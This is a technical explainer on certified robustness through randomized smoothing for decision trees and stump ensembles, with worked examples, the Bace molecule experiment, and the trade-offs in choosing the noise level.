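Suppose the five-feature tree tested x4 in place of x5. It would then output x4 if x1 = 0 or if x1 = x2 = x3 = 1. The two branches would share a feature, although no path would test it twice.

The recursion for the plain score still works because each noisy copy follows only one of the branches, so it is tested on x4 at most once. The score at (1,1,1,1) is 0.832, as before. But the program for the worst attack treats the two tests of x4 as separate features, so it counts flipping x4 in both branches as two flips instead of one.

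At radius 1, the program therefore flips x4 only in the branch for 1, computes a score of 0.621 and certifies the answer. The certificate is false because flipping x4 changes both branches at once and reduces the score to 0.496, so the smoothed answer becomes 0. The agnostic bound is exact for this tree because every leaf with the answer 0 requires x4 = 0, so flipping x4 triples the total probability of that answer.

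The program can also err in the other direction, by computing a score lower than any real attack can achieve. This can happen when it flips a shared feature in one branch but not in the other, which no real attacker can do. The program may then fail to certify a safe input.

One way around the problem is to give the attacker the full budget in each branch instead of dividing it. A real attack with r flips never changes more than r features in either branch, so the result is a valid lower bound on the score as long as no path repeats a feature. For the tree with the shared x4, this bound is 0.496, which is the true minimum. But the bound is also 0.496 for the original five-feature tree, where the true minimum is 0.621, and this is too loose to certify the prediction.

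Another way is to fix which shared features the attacker flips, run the program on the other features with the remaining budget, and repeat this for every choice. The result is exact, but the number of runs grows quickly, from 466 with 30 shared features and a radius of 2 to about 1.3 million with 200 shared features and a radius of 3.

If a path tests the same feature twice, the recursion gets even the plain score wrong. Noise is applied to each feature once per noisy copy, so the second test must agree with the first, but the recursion treats the tests as independent. Suppose a tree tests x1 three times in a row and outputs 1 only if x1 = 1 in all three tests. This tree just outputs x1, and its true score when x1 = 1 is 0.75. The recursion gives 0.75³ = 0.42, which is wrongly below ½.

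This is easy to repair for binary features, because a repeated test has only one possible result and can be deleted from the tree. A second test on the same numerical feature can't simply be deleted, because it can narrow the interval further.

The restriction also limits which functions a tree can represent. No restricted tree can output 1 when exactly one of two features is 1 and 0 otherwise, because it would have to test the second feature in both branches of the first. In the lender's case, a tree could not test missed payments both for applicants with low incomes and for those with high incomes.

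### Training a restricted tree for noise

A smoothed classifier needs a base model that works well on noisy inputs, so Lee and colleagues adapt the usual training procedure to account for the noise without sampling any noisy records.

In ordinary training, each record follows one path, and each node uses only the records that reach it. In the smoothed version, every training record reaches every node with some probability. That probability is 1 at the root, and each test multiplies it by α for the branch that matches the record's feature and by β for the other branch. With α = 0.75, a record that matches all ten tests on a path reaches the end with probability 5.6%, and one that matches nine of them reaches it with probability 1.9%.

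The procedure then chooses splits by a weighted Gini impurity, which counts each record in proportion to its arrival probability. This would equal the ordinary Gini impurity if every arrival probability were 0 or 1. The printed formula covers only one of the two groups a split creates, so one has to average the results for both as usual.

If ten records, five of each class, have a feature that always equals the label, splitting on it lowers ordinary Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0, and training stops because the groups are pure. With α = 0.75, each branch receives a total weight of 3.75 from one class and 1.25 from the other, so the weighted impurity is 0.375.

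Since some impurity remains, more tests can still reduce it. If a second feature also equals the label, testing it in one of the branches reduces that branch's impurity from 0.375 to 0.30. The resulting tree can use several features that carry the same information, while an ordinary tree would use only one.

This redundancy can make the difference between a fragile answer and a certified one. A smoothed tree with only one test has a score of 0.75 when its feature is 1, and a single flip lowers this to 0.25. Now suppose five features, a to e, all equal the label, and a tree uses them as follows:

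- If a = 1, test b. If b = 1, answer 1, and otherwise output c.
- If a = 0, test d. If d = 0, answer 0, and otherwise output e.

When all five features are 1, the score is 0.844. Flipping feature a lowers it the most of any single flip, to 0.656, so the answer is safe at radius 1.

Training proceeds level by level to a fixed depth, and each new test must use a feature that the tree has not yet tested. Tests near the root are therefore chosen from most of the features, and those at the bottom from whatever is left. A full tree of depth 10, the limit that Lee and colleagues chose for their molecule data, would use 1,023 of the 1,024 available features. The ban on repeated features also prevents a mistake in training. Since records with x1 = 0 still have some weight in the branch for x1 = 1, a second test of x1 there would seem to separate the classes further, even though every actual noisy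 copy that reaches that branch has x1 = 1.

The training pseudocode gives records with a 1 the higher probability on the left, whereas the attack program gives them the higher probability on the right. Either convention works, but the two programs can only be combined if both use the same one.

Lee and colleagues don't measure how much this training contributes on its own. Horváth and colleagues tested a similar idea on ensembles of stumps for breast-cancer data, with Gaussian noise. At an l2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 86.1% when training used exact probabilities, 75.2% when it used randomly perturbed records, and 25.5% when it left out the noise. Their models and noise differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so the benefit may not be the same size for restricted trees.

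### Has later work lifted the restriction?

Later work has lifted it for the score, but apparently not for the worst attack.

Horváth and colleagues compute an exact score for any single tree, even one that repeats features. They calculate the probability that a noisy copy of the input falls inside each leaf box, so two tests of income become a single interval and the noise is counted only once. They then convert the score into a certified radius using formulas that hold for every classifier. The resulting certificates are valid for trees that reuse features but can miss robustness that comes from the tree's structure, as the agnostic bound does for the five-feature tree.

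*Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) also adds up the probabilities of leaf boxes, and extends the method to random forests and boosted trees. It measures the probability that random distortion, such as measurement error, leaves the ordinary tree's answer unchanged. A high probability doesn't rule out a nearby input with a different answer, since the method doesn't search for the worst change.

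The exact worst attack is harder to find when features are numerical. An attacker can move each feature by any amount, and every small movement changes the probabilities of many leaves at once. The attack is therefore no longer a short list of flips that can be divided between the branches, even if the tree tests each feature only once.

Recent applications of smoothing still largely treat trees like any other classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to XGBoost and LightGBM models whose inputs include counts and binary flags. It uses continuous noise and a certificate that does not use the trees' structure. It leaves discrete noise for mixed features to future work.

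## What does smoothing change compared with the ordinary tree?

With α = 0.75, smoothing changes the five-feature tree's answer on only one of its 32 inputs. At (1,1,1,0,1), the ordinary tree outputs 0, but the smoothed tree outputs 1 with a score of 0.621. The ordinary tree outputs 1 on four of the five inputs that differ from this one in a single feature, so it mostly outputs 1 on noisy copies of this input.

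| | Ordinary tree | Smoothed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the answer 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Inputs that survive every single flip | 4 | 7 |
| Inputs that survive every pair of flips | 0 | 0 |

The three additional robust inputs are (1,1,1,1,1), (1,1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,0,1). In the ordinary tree, exactly one flip changes the answer for each input, and that flip always leads to (1,1,1,0,1). Smoothing changes the answer at (1,1,1,0,1) to 1, which makes all three inputs robust.

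The agnostic bound certifies only four of the seven robust inputs. It misses these same three because their score is 0.832 and the bound requires more than 0.8333. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that smoothing had not increased the number of robust inputs, since the ordinary tree already has four.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on the correct answer for (1,1,1,0,1). If the ordinary tree is right on all 32 inputs, smoothing lowers accuracy from 100% to 97% and raises certified accuracy at radius 1 from 12.5% to 22%. In that case, flipping x4 at (1,1,1,1,1) should change the answer, but the certificate guarantees that the smoothed tree's answer stays the same. If the ordinary tree's 0 came from one mislabelled training record, smoothing has removed an error, though the certificate is the same as in the first case.

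### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a lender certifies the smoothed tree at (1,1,1,1,1) but keeps using the ordinary tree because it is simpler. The certificate gives the lender no protection, because it covers only the smoothed tree. Flipping x4 still changes the ordinary tree's answer.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate only bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. It can't show whether the answer is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the input. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier ignores its input.

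An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. Both trees output 0 for (0,0,0,1,0). Flipping x1 and x5 produces (1,0,0,1,1). The smoothed tree outputs 1 for this altered input with a score of 0.926, the highest of all 32 inputs, and certifies it at radius 1.

The certificate can rule out some tampering if the attacker's changes are reliably limited. If the attacker can flip at most one feature and the record received is certified at radius 1, the original record had the same answer, because it is within that radius of the received record. In the example above, the attacker needed two flips.

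Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. With most methods, a certificate may be missing only because the bound is loose, but for a smoothed restricted tree, a missing certificate proves that a successful attack exists, because the dynamic program finds the exact worst case.

### Many paths instead of one

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, describe decision trees as transparent about how they reach an outcome. In the ordinary five-feature tree, the answer at (1,1,1,1,1) is fully explained by the first four features all being 1. In the smoothed tree, only 32% of the noisy copies follow that path. The rest end in the other five leaves, and the score of 0.832 is a sum over the four leaves with the answer 1.

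The explanation becomes much harder to read in a larger tree. With ten levels of tests and α = 0.8, about 11% of noisy copies follow the original path to its end, and the rest are spread over up to 1,023 other leaves. One can still list the leaves that contribute most, or the flips that would lower the score most, but a single short chain of reasons no longer explains the score.

This weakens one argument for smoothing trees. In their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work, Lee and colleagues defended the tree example partly by citing its "unique role in interpretability".

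One of the reviewers for NeurIPS (2019) suspected that a smoothed tree might be equivalent to some other kind of robust classifier. For the five-feature tree with α = 0.75, this is easy to confirm. The following ordinary tree gives the same answer as the smoothed tree on all 32 inputs:

- Test x5. If x5 = 1, output 1.
- If x5 = 0, test x1. If x1 = 0, output 0.
- If x1 = 1, test x2 and then x3, and output 1 as soon as either is 0.
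- If both are 1, output x4.

This tree needs no noise, has one readable path per input and is exactly as robust as the smoothed tree. In effect, smoothing has moved x5 to the root. A rewrite like this always exists for binary features, because a tree can represent any yes-or-no function of them. But with 1,024 features, the rewritten tree could be too large to build or read.

### The Bace experiment

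Lee and colleagues tested their smoothed tree on Bace, a set of 1,513 molecules with measured activity against BACE-1, an enzyme that is a drug target in Alzheimer's disease. According to *BenchMake* (2025), a molecule counts as active if its IC50, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity, is at most 100 nanomolar. The tree predicts whether a molecule is active from its Morgan fingerprint, a set of 1,024 binary features that record the presence or absence of various chemical substructures.

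They trained on 80% of the molecules, tuned on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%, or about 151 molecules. They split the data by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, so that no test molecule had the same core as a training molecule. *MoleculeNet* (2017), a collection of chemistry benchmarks, also uses a scaffold split for Bace. For both the smoothed and the ordinary tree, they tried depth limits from 6 to 10 and chose 10. For the smoothed tree, they also tried five values of α from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8.

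Lee and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active molecule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To measure robustness, they let an attacker alter a limited share of the test molecules, flipping up to r features in each. They then calculate the lowest AUC the attacker can cause.

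The attacker wants active molecules to score lower and inactive ones to score higher. The worst change to each molecule doesn't depend on the others, so the program can calculate all of these changes first. It then has to choose which molecules to alter, as in this invented example:

| Molecule | Original score | Worst score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Active A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Active B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
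| Inactive C | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Inactive D | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Without an attack, both active molecules score above both inactive ones, so the AUC is 1. Altering B alone or C alone reverses one of the four pairs and lowers the AUC to 0.75. Altering both B and C still gives 0.75, because both changes reverse the same pair. Of all the choices of two molecules, altering B and D lowers the AUC the most, to 0.5, even though altering D alone has no effect. Because the changes interact in this way, Lee and colleagues use an integer program to choose which molecules to alter.

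They attacked the smoothed tree with the exact dynamic program and the ordinary tree with a greedy search. The weaker attack didn't make the ordinary tree look too robust, because one flip always moved an active molecule's score to 0 and an inactive molecule's score to 1, and no attack could do more damage. The ordinary tree's results are therefore the same at every radius, and its AUC is 0 if the attacker can alter every test molecule.

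The smoothed tree was consistently more robust. Part of this advantage comes from the noise and applies to any tree. With α = 0.8, one flip can change any smoothed score by at most α − β = 0.6, so it cannot move a score from 1 to 0. The limit for two flips is also 0.6.

A deep restricted tree usually limits further how much flipping a feature can change the score. Only 13% of noisy copies reach the tenth test on the original path, so flipping the feature tested there changes the score by at most 0.08. Flipping a feature near the root can change the score much more, but there are few such features.

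The agnostic bound ignores this structure. Lee and colleagues found that it was lower than the exact worst-case probability by an average of 0.358 at radius 1 and 0.402 at radius 2. With α = 0.8, the largest possible difference is 0.6 at either radius, so the bound was far too pessimistic for this tree. For a molecule whose predicted class has probability 0.8, the agnostic bound at radius 1 is 0.2. If the difference for that molecule were average, its exact worst-case probability would be about 0.56, which is enough for a certificate.

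These averages come from the training data and don't show how many molecules gain a certificate from the exact method. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Lee and colleagues to add the agnostic bound to the AUC curves, which would have shown its effect on the test results, but the published paper gives only the average differences.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment supports the claim that a tree-aware certificate can be much stronger than an agnostic one. It is weaker evidence that smoothed trees are useful in practice, since it covers one small dataset and reports AUC only as curves, without numerical values. *BARTSmiles* (2022) warns that results on Bace are sensitive to the choice of scaffold split. Lee and colleagues report similar results with a random split, which makes it less likely that their finding depends on one favorable split.

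A single tree is also a weak model for this task. In a similar setup with 2,048 fingerprint features, Lee and Jaakkola measured an average AUC of 0.652 for an ordinary tree and 0.869 for a random forest. A smoothed tree could therefore be far more robust than an ordinary tree and still rank molecules worse than an unprotected forest when there is no attack.

The ban on repeated features probably makes the tree even weaker. In a fully split tree of depth 10, the 512 tests on the bottom level must each use a different one of the 513 features not used higher up, and many of those may not help to predict activity. Lee and colleagues tried depths up to 10, and a full tree of depth 11 would need 2,047 features, more than the 1,024 available.

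The experiment also doesn't include a third tree with the same noise-aware training but no noise at prediction time, so it can't separate the benefit of the training from that of the noise.

### How much noise to use

Lowering α adds noise, which tends to increase the certified radius but can erase the differences between inputs. The five-feature tree shows the full range of these effects.

| α | Inputs with the same answer as the ordinary tree | Inputs with the answer 0 | Inputs that survive every single flip | Inputs the agnostic bound certifies |
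|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 32 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 31 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 29 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.65 | 23 | 1 | 26 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 22 | 0 | 32 | 23 |

When α is above about 0.83, the smoothed tree makes the same predictions as the ordinary tree, so it is no more robust. When α is below about 0.64, it predicts 1 for every input. No attack can change that prediction, even by flipping all five features, but the classifier is useless. Stump ensembles can end up predicting one class for every input in the same way.

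Certified accuracy can fail to reveal this collapse. If the ordinary tree's answers are all correct, certified accuracy at radius 1 is 22% with α = 0.75. It rises to 69% with α = 0.6, where the smoothed tree always answers 1, because 1 is the correct answer for 22 of the 32 inputs. Choosing α by certified accuracy alone would therefore select the constant classifier.

AUC may not reveal it either, because AUC compares scores with each other and not with the cut-off of ½. With α = 0.6, every score is above ½, but inputs of class 0 still tend to score lower, and the AUC is 0.95. The Bace curves therefore don't show how often the smoothed tree would predict the right class.

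Raising the cut-off to 0.65 makes the tree with α = 0.6 useful again. It then gives the same 32 answers as the tree with α = 0.75 and a cut-off of ½, and has the same seven robust inputs. In this example, the heavier noise added robustness only by pushing every score to one side of the cut-off.

Larger models show a similar trade-off. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, studied neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rose from 0.12 to 1, accuracy fell from 93% to 73% on the best class and from 68% to 21% on the worst. They trace this to the shape of the region the classifier assigns to each class. A region surrounded by other classes shrinks under smoothing because much of the noise lands outside it. The ordinary tree's 0 at (1,1,1,0,1) disappears for a similar reason.

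An average certified radius can mislead if it leaves out misclassified images. In the same study, the average among correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80 as the noise level increased from 0.12 to 3. When misclassified images counted as zero, the average peaked at 0.51 at a noise level of 0.5 and fell to 0.32 at a noise level of 3.

More noise may not help at large radii. In the ImageNet experiment by Lee and colleagues, adding noise by reducing α from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered certified accuracy at every radius from 0 to 7, with a drop from 17.6% to 10% at radius 7.

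Sparse binary data can tolerate very little noise of this kind. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping each possible link in the Cora-ML citation network with probability 0.01 would add about 28 false links per paper, while the average paper has six real ones. In the Bace experiment, α = 0.8 flips about 205 of a molecule's 1,024 features in each noisy copy. If the molecule has 50 of the substructures, each copy loses 10 and gains 195 false ones on average.

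A tree can tolerate this noise better than a model that uses every feature, because each noisy copy passes through only ten tests, and on average two of them go the wrong way. Separate flip probabilities for ones and zeros might reduce the damage further, but Lee and colleagues used a single α for both.

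## How is smoothing applied to ensembles and numerical features?

The exact attack on a smoothed tree applies to a single tree with binary features. Most trees in use belong to ensembles and test numerical features such as income. For these models even p is hard to compute, because a noisy copy of the input lands in one leaf of every tree, and an ensemble of 500 stumps on different features has 2^500 combinations of leaves.

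Horváth and colleagues compute p exactly for ensembles of stumps, so they don't need sampling. They then put p into radius formulas that hold for any classifier, so the radius is still limited by the worst classifier with that p. Most ensembles of deeper trees still need sampling.

### Merging stumps that test the same feature

Every stump in these ensembles outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the ensemble predicts 1 if the average is above 0.5. Smoothing the ensemble requires the share of noisy copies of the input for which this average is above 0.5. That share depends on the whole distribution of the ensemble's output, so it can't be determined from the mean output alone, although the mean is easy to compute because means add up.

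The noise on each feature is independent, so stumps that test different features have independent outputs, but stumps that test the same feature do not. For example, if an income is above 50 after noise is added, it is also above 30. Horváth and colleagues therefore add together all the stumps that test the same feature to form a meta-stump, which is a step function of that feature alone. The outputs of different meta-stumps are independent.

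Take three stumps that test two features, u and v, each between 0 and 10.

| Stump | Test | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u at most 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | u at most 7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | v at most 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An average above 0.5 means a total above 1.5. The input u = 8, v = 5 gives a total of 2.4, so the answer is 1. Smoothing adds uniform noise between −5 and 5 to each feature, so the noisy u lies between 3 and 13 and the noisy v between 0 and 10.

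The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the noisy value gives the probability that the value is at most a given number. The probability that the noisy value lands on one step of a meta-stump is the CDF at the step's upper end minus the CDF at its lower end. For the middle step of u, this is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

| Meta-stump | Range | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | at most 4 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.1 |
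| u | above 4, at most 7 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.3 |
| u | above 7 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | 0.6 |
| v | at most 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| v | above 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

### Adding up the features

The program combines the meta-stumps one at a time and keeps a list of possible totals with their probabilities. It starts with a total of 0, which has probability 1. Each meta-stump splits every total on the list into several new ones, and the program merges any that are equal. After u, the list holds 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6. After v, it is complete:

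| Total | Combinations | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 + 0.3, or 0.6 + 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 + 0.3, or 1.1 + 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 + 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 1 |

The smoothed ensemble answers 1 with p = 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84.

Merging shortens the list only when totals coincide, and leaf values such as 0.3172 and 0.6049 would rarely produce equal totals. Horváth and colleagues therefore round every leaf value to a grid, usually of 100 steps. An ensemble of 500 stumps then has at most 50,001 possible totals. On one task, with about 2,000 images and over 500 stumps, certifying the whole test set took 1.2 seconds.

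Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values when they build the smoothed model, so p is exact for that model and the rounding does not loosen the certificate, unlike the rounding in Wang and colleagues' program. However, a grid that is too coarse can make the model inaccurate. With three steps, an ensemble for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 5s predicted the same digit for every image. Results changed little beyond 50 steps.

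### From p to a certificate

For uniform noise between −5 and 5, a p of 0.84 gives a certified l1 radius of 5 × (2 × 0.84 − 1) = 3.4. In the example, the certified radius can't be larger, because lowering u by 3.4 brings p down to exactly 0.5. Changing v alone never brings p below 0.6, so an attacker who could only change v would always fail. The formula still gives 3.4 for that attacker, because it uses only p. The method computes p exactly, but the radius it certifies may not match the size of the smallest successful attack.

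The ordinary ensemble is slightly more robust at this input, since changing its prediction requires an l1 perturbation of 4. Smoothing makes the guarantee easier to compute, because the smoothed certificate needs only one pass through the features, while exact verification of an ordinary stump ensemble under l1 is NP-complete.

With Gaussian noise, only the probabilities of the steps change. For a standard deviation of 5, they are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58 for u, and 0.27 and 0.73 for v. This gives p = 0.73 and a certified l2 radius of about 3.1.

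Horváth and colleagues also certified an ensemble that distinguishes images of 1s from images of 5s, both exactly and with 100,000 noisy copies per image. The noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy, 100,000 samples | Certified accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 65.3% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 40.5% |

The drop to zero occurs because 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 3.8 standard deviations, or 1.9 here. The average certified radius was 1.627 with sampling and 2.161 with exact evaluation. The paper reports an increase of 33.1%, although these two figures give 32.8%.

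With uniform noise, the difference almost disappears (3.456 versus 3.467). The l1 radius grows linearly with p, so it shrinks very little when sampling can't establish a small part of p. Under Gaussian noise, the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1, so missing the same small part shrinks it a great deal.

Exact evaluation took about 0.0006 seconds per image in this experiment. Park and colleagues estimated that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs by sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Much of that difference is due to the size of the networks, since a stump takes almost no time to run.

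### Categorical features

Adding Gaussian noise to a category such as "married" or "divorced" makes no sense, so Horváth and colleagues leave categorical features free of noise and calculate the attacker's best changes to them directly. Their joint certificate covers up to r₀ changed categories together with any change to the numerical features within a stated l1 or l2 radius.

Each categorical feature gets its own stump, with one output per category. As in the l0 check for ordinary stump ensembles, the program adds up the r₀ largest drops that the attacker could cause, here by switching categories, and subtracts the sum from every total in the distribution. This gives the exact worst case for the categories because no noise affects them. If the correct answer is 0, the program uses the largest increases instead.

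Suppose the example also has two categorical features, each with one stump. The first of these stumps outputs 0.7, which an attack could lower to 0.2, and the second outputs 0.6, which an attack could lower to 0.3. The ensemble now has five stumps, so the answer is 1 if their outputs sum to more than 2.5. Without an attack on the categories, the four possible totals are 2.2, 2.7, 3.2 and 3.7.

| Categories the attacker may change | Totals after the worst change | p | Certified l1 radius for the numbers |
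|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2, 2.7, 3.2, 3.7 | 0.98 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.7, 2.2, 2.7, 3.2 | 0.84 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.4, 1.9, 2.4, 2.9 | 0.48 | none |

The middle row means that an attacker who changes one category and moves u and v by less than 3.4 in total cannot alter the answer.

Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on two datasets, Adult and Credit. Adult has eight categorical and six numerical features. Credit, which is used to predict whether a borrower will default, has 13 categorical and seven numerical features. They scaled the numerical features by their standard deviations, so an l2 radius of 1 allows a shift of one standard deviation in one feature. The classes differ in size, so the table gives balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes.

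| Features in the model | Categories changed | Adult, l2 radius 0 | Adult, 0.5 | Adult, 1.0 | Credit, 0 | Credit, 0.5 | Credit, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | – | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% | 56.1% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| Both | 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| Both | 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| Both | 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
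| Both | 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Adding categorical features makes the models much harder to fool by changing numerical features, because an attacker who changes only numerical features can't affect the categorical part of the total. At an l2 radius of 1, the Adult model with both kinds of feature scores 21.5% even after two categories are changed, compared with 14.5% for the model with only numerical features.

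The guarantees still weaken quickly as the radius grows. A model that always gave the same answer would have a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at every radius, because it would always be right on one class and wrong on the other. On Credit, balanced certified accuracy falls to about 50% when the attacker can change just one category. The Credit results also come from a favourable split of the data, since the average with no attack over five different splits was 65.3%, compared with 74.1% on the split used.

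Horváth and colleagues restricted categorical stumps to two outputs, 0.375 and 0.625, to limit the damage from a changed category. Unrestricted outputs raised accuracy slightly but made the worst case significantly worse.

### Training stumps for noise

Horváth and colleagues train stumps for noisy inputs much as Lee and colleagues train a restricted tree. Each record counts toward both sides of a threshold, and its weight on each side is the probability that a noisy copy of it lands on that side. Horváth and colleagues choose the threshold that leaves the classes least mixed within each side, as measured by entropy, a measure similar to Gini impurity. Each leaf's value is the share of class 1 among the noisy copies that land in it.

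They prove that this choice maximizes likelihood, meaning that no other threshold and leaf values make the labels of the noisy training records more probable. In practice, they try thresholds 0.01 apart. The basic ensemble has one such stump per feature, except for features whose best split still leaves the labels too mixed.

In a small example, a feature has the value 0 for ten records, eight of class 0 and two of class 1, and the value 0.6 for six more records of class 1. The threshold is 0.2, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

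| Training | Left leaf | Right leaf | Mean output for a record at 0 | Mean output for a record at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Noise-aware | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The noise is strong enough that each record lands on both sides of the threshold fairly often. With the ordinary leaf values, both means are above 0.5. The average output of an ensemble of many such stumps is close to the mean, so the ensemble tends to predict 1 for both records. The noise-aware leaf values are less extreme, but they put the two means on opposite sides of 0.5.

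Horváth and colleagues saw such a collapse on breast-cancer data with this amount of noise. Their ensemble trained on clean records classified only 26.3% of the test records correctly after smoothing, even with no attack. Training on randomly perturbed records gave 99.3%, and training with the exact probabilities gave 100.0%. Lin and colleagues show that neural networks also lose certified accuracy sharply if their training data contain no noise.

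With uniform noise, noise-aware training can choose thresholds outside the range of the original features. Pixel values in the digit images lie between 0 and 1, but when the noise ranged from −2 to 2, every threshold for telling 2s from 6s was either below −1 or above 1.9. These thresholds work because the noise is bounded. After noise is added, a pixel with the value 1 can't fall below −1, while a pixel with the value 0 does so a quarter of the time. A noisy value below −1 therefore rules out an original value of 1.

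Without noise, all the images fall on the same side of each of these thresholds, so the base ensemble gives them all the same answer. The smoothed ensemble classifies 96.2% of them correctly. This kind of split does not appear with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

Such ensembles tolerate heavy uniform noise. With noise between −8 and 8, an ensemble distinguishing 1s from 5s reached a certified accuracy of 87.4% at an l1 radius of 4, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

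### Two boosting schemes

The basic ensemble trains its stumps separately. Horváth and colleagues add two boosting methods that focus training on the records that remain uncertified.

RobTreeBoost adapts gradient boosting by computing the ensemble's remaining error from the output that enough noisy copies reach to earn a certificate. In the two-feature example, a certificate at an l1 radius of 4 requires p to be at least 0.9. The highest total that at least 90% of the noisy copies reach is 1.4, an average of 0.47. If the correct class is 1, the remaining error is 0.53. Ordinary boosting would use the output on the unperturbed input, 0.8, and compute an error of only 0.2. RobTreeBoost therefore continues to correct the output for this record when ordinary boosting would have little error left to correct.

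RobAdaBoost trains 20 stump ensembles one after another and combines them by weighted vote. After training each ensemble, it increases the weight of every training record that the ensemble did not both classify correctly and certify at the target radius. Ensembles that certify more of the weighted records get a larger vote. The voters are whole ensembles because a single stump often can't reach the p that a certificate requires.

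To certify the vote, the program sorts the ensembles from largest to smallest certified radius and adds up their weights until the sum exceeds half of the total. Suppose three ensembles all predict 1, with weights 2, 1.5 and 1 and certified radii 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The ensembles with radii 1.2 and 0.9 have a combined weight of 3 out of 4.5, so the vote is certified up to a radius of 0.9.

### How much better are the certificates?

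Horváth and colleagues used RobTreeBoost for the medical data and RobAdaBoost for the images, and compared their certified accuracies with those that Wang and colleagues reported for ordinary stump ensembles.

| Data | Distance and radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed, no boosting | Smoothed, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | l1, 1.0 | 83.8% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | l1, 1.0 | 66.5% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
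| MNIST, 2 or 6 | l2, 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes | l2, 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| Breast cancer | l2, 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Diabetes | l1, 0.05 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 72.1% |

The largest gain is for 2s and 6s under l2, where accuracy with no attack also rose, from 86.3% to 96.3%. Boosting helped in most cases but made no difference in this one.

The table compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from tighter certificates. The two groups trained their ensembles differently, and one certified ordinary models while the other certified smoothed ones. Wang and colleagues' program came within 0.1 percentage points of an exact solver in their l1 tests, so a better verifier could hardly have improved those results. The l1 gains must therefore come mainly from more robust models.

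The breast-cancer results are also less certain than those for images. The unboosted model classified 100.0% of the test records correctly with no attack, but its accuracy averaged 93.3% over five different splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. For the image data, the standard deviations were mostly below 1 point.

### Large radii from a useless model

A classifier that predicts the same class for every input has p = 1, so the Gaussian formula gives it an infinite certified radius. An ensemble that almost always predicts the same class under noise comes close to this and can therefore have a very large average radius. The following ensembles distinguish 2s from 6s.

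| Noise | Training | Accuracy with no attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 4 | ordinary | 51.9% | 12.17 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 4 | noise-aware | 95.1% | 1.65 |
| Uniform, −16 to 16 | ordinary | 51.9% | 8.30 |
| Uniform, −16 to 16 | noisy samples | 96.4% | 6.65 |
| Uniform, −16 to 16 | noise-aware | 96.2% | 8.57 |

The ordinary ensembles predict the same digit for every image, which is correct for 51.9% of them. Under Gaussian noise, the ordinary ensemble's average certified radius is more than seven times that of the accurate model, even though misclassified images count as zero in the average. Under uniform noise, the certified radius can't exceed the noise range, which limits this distortion, but the ordinary ensemble still has a larger average radius than one of the two accurate models.

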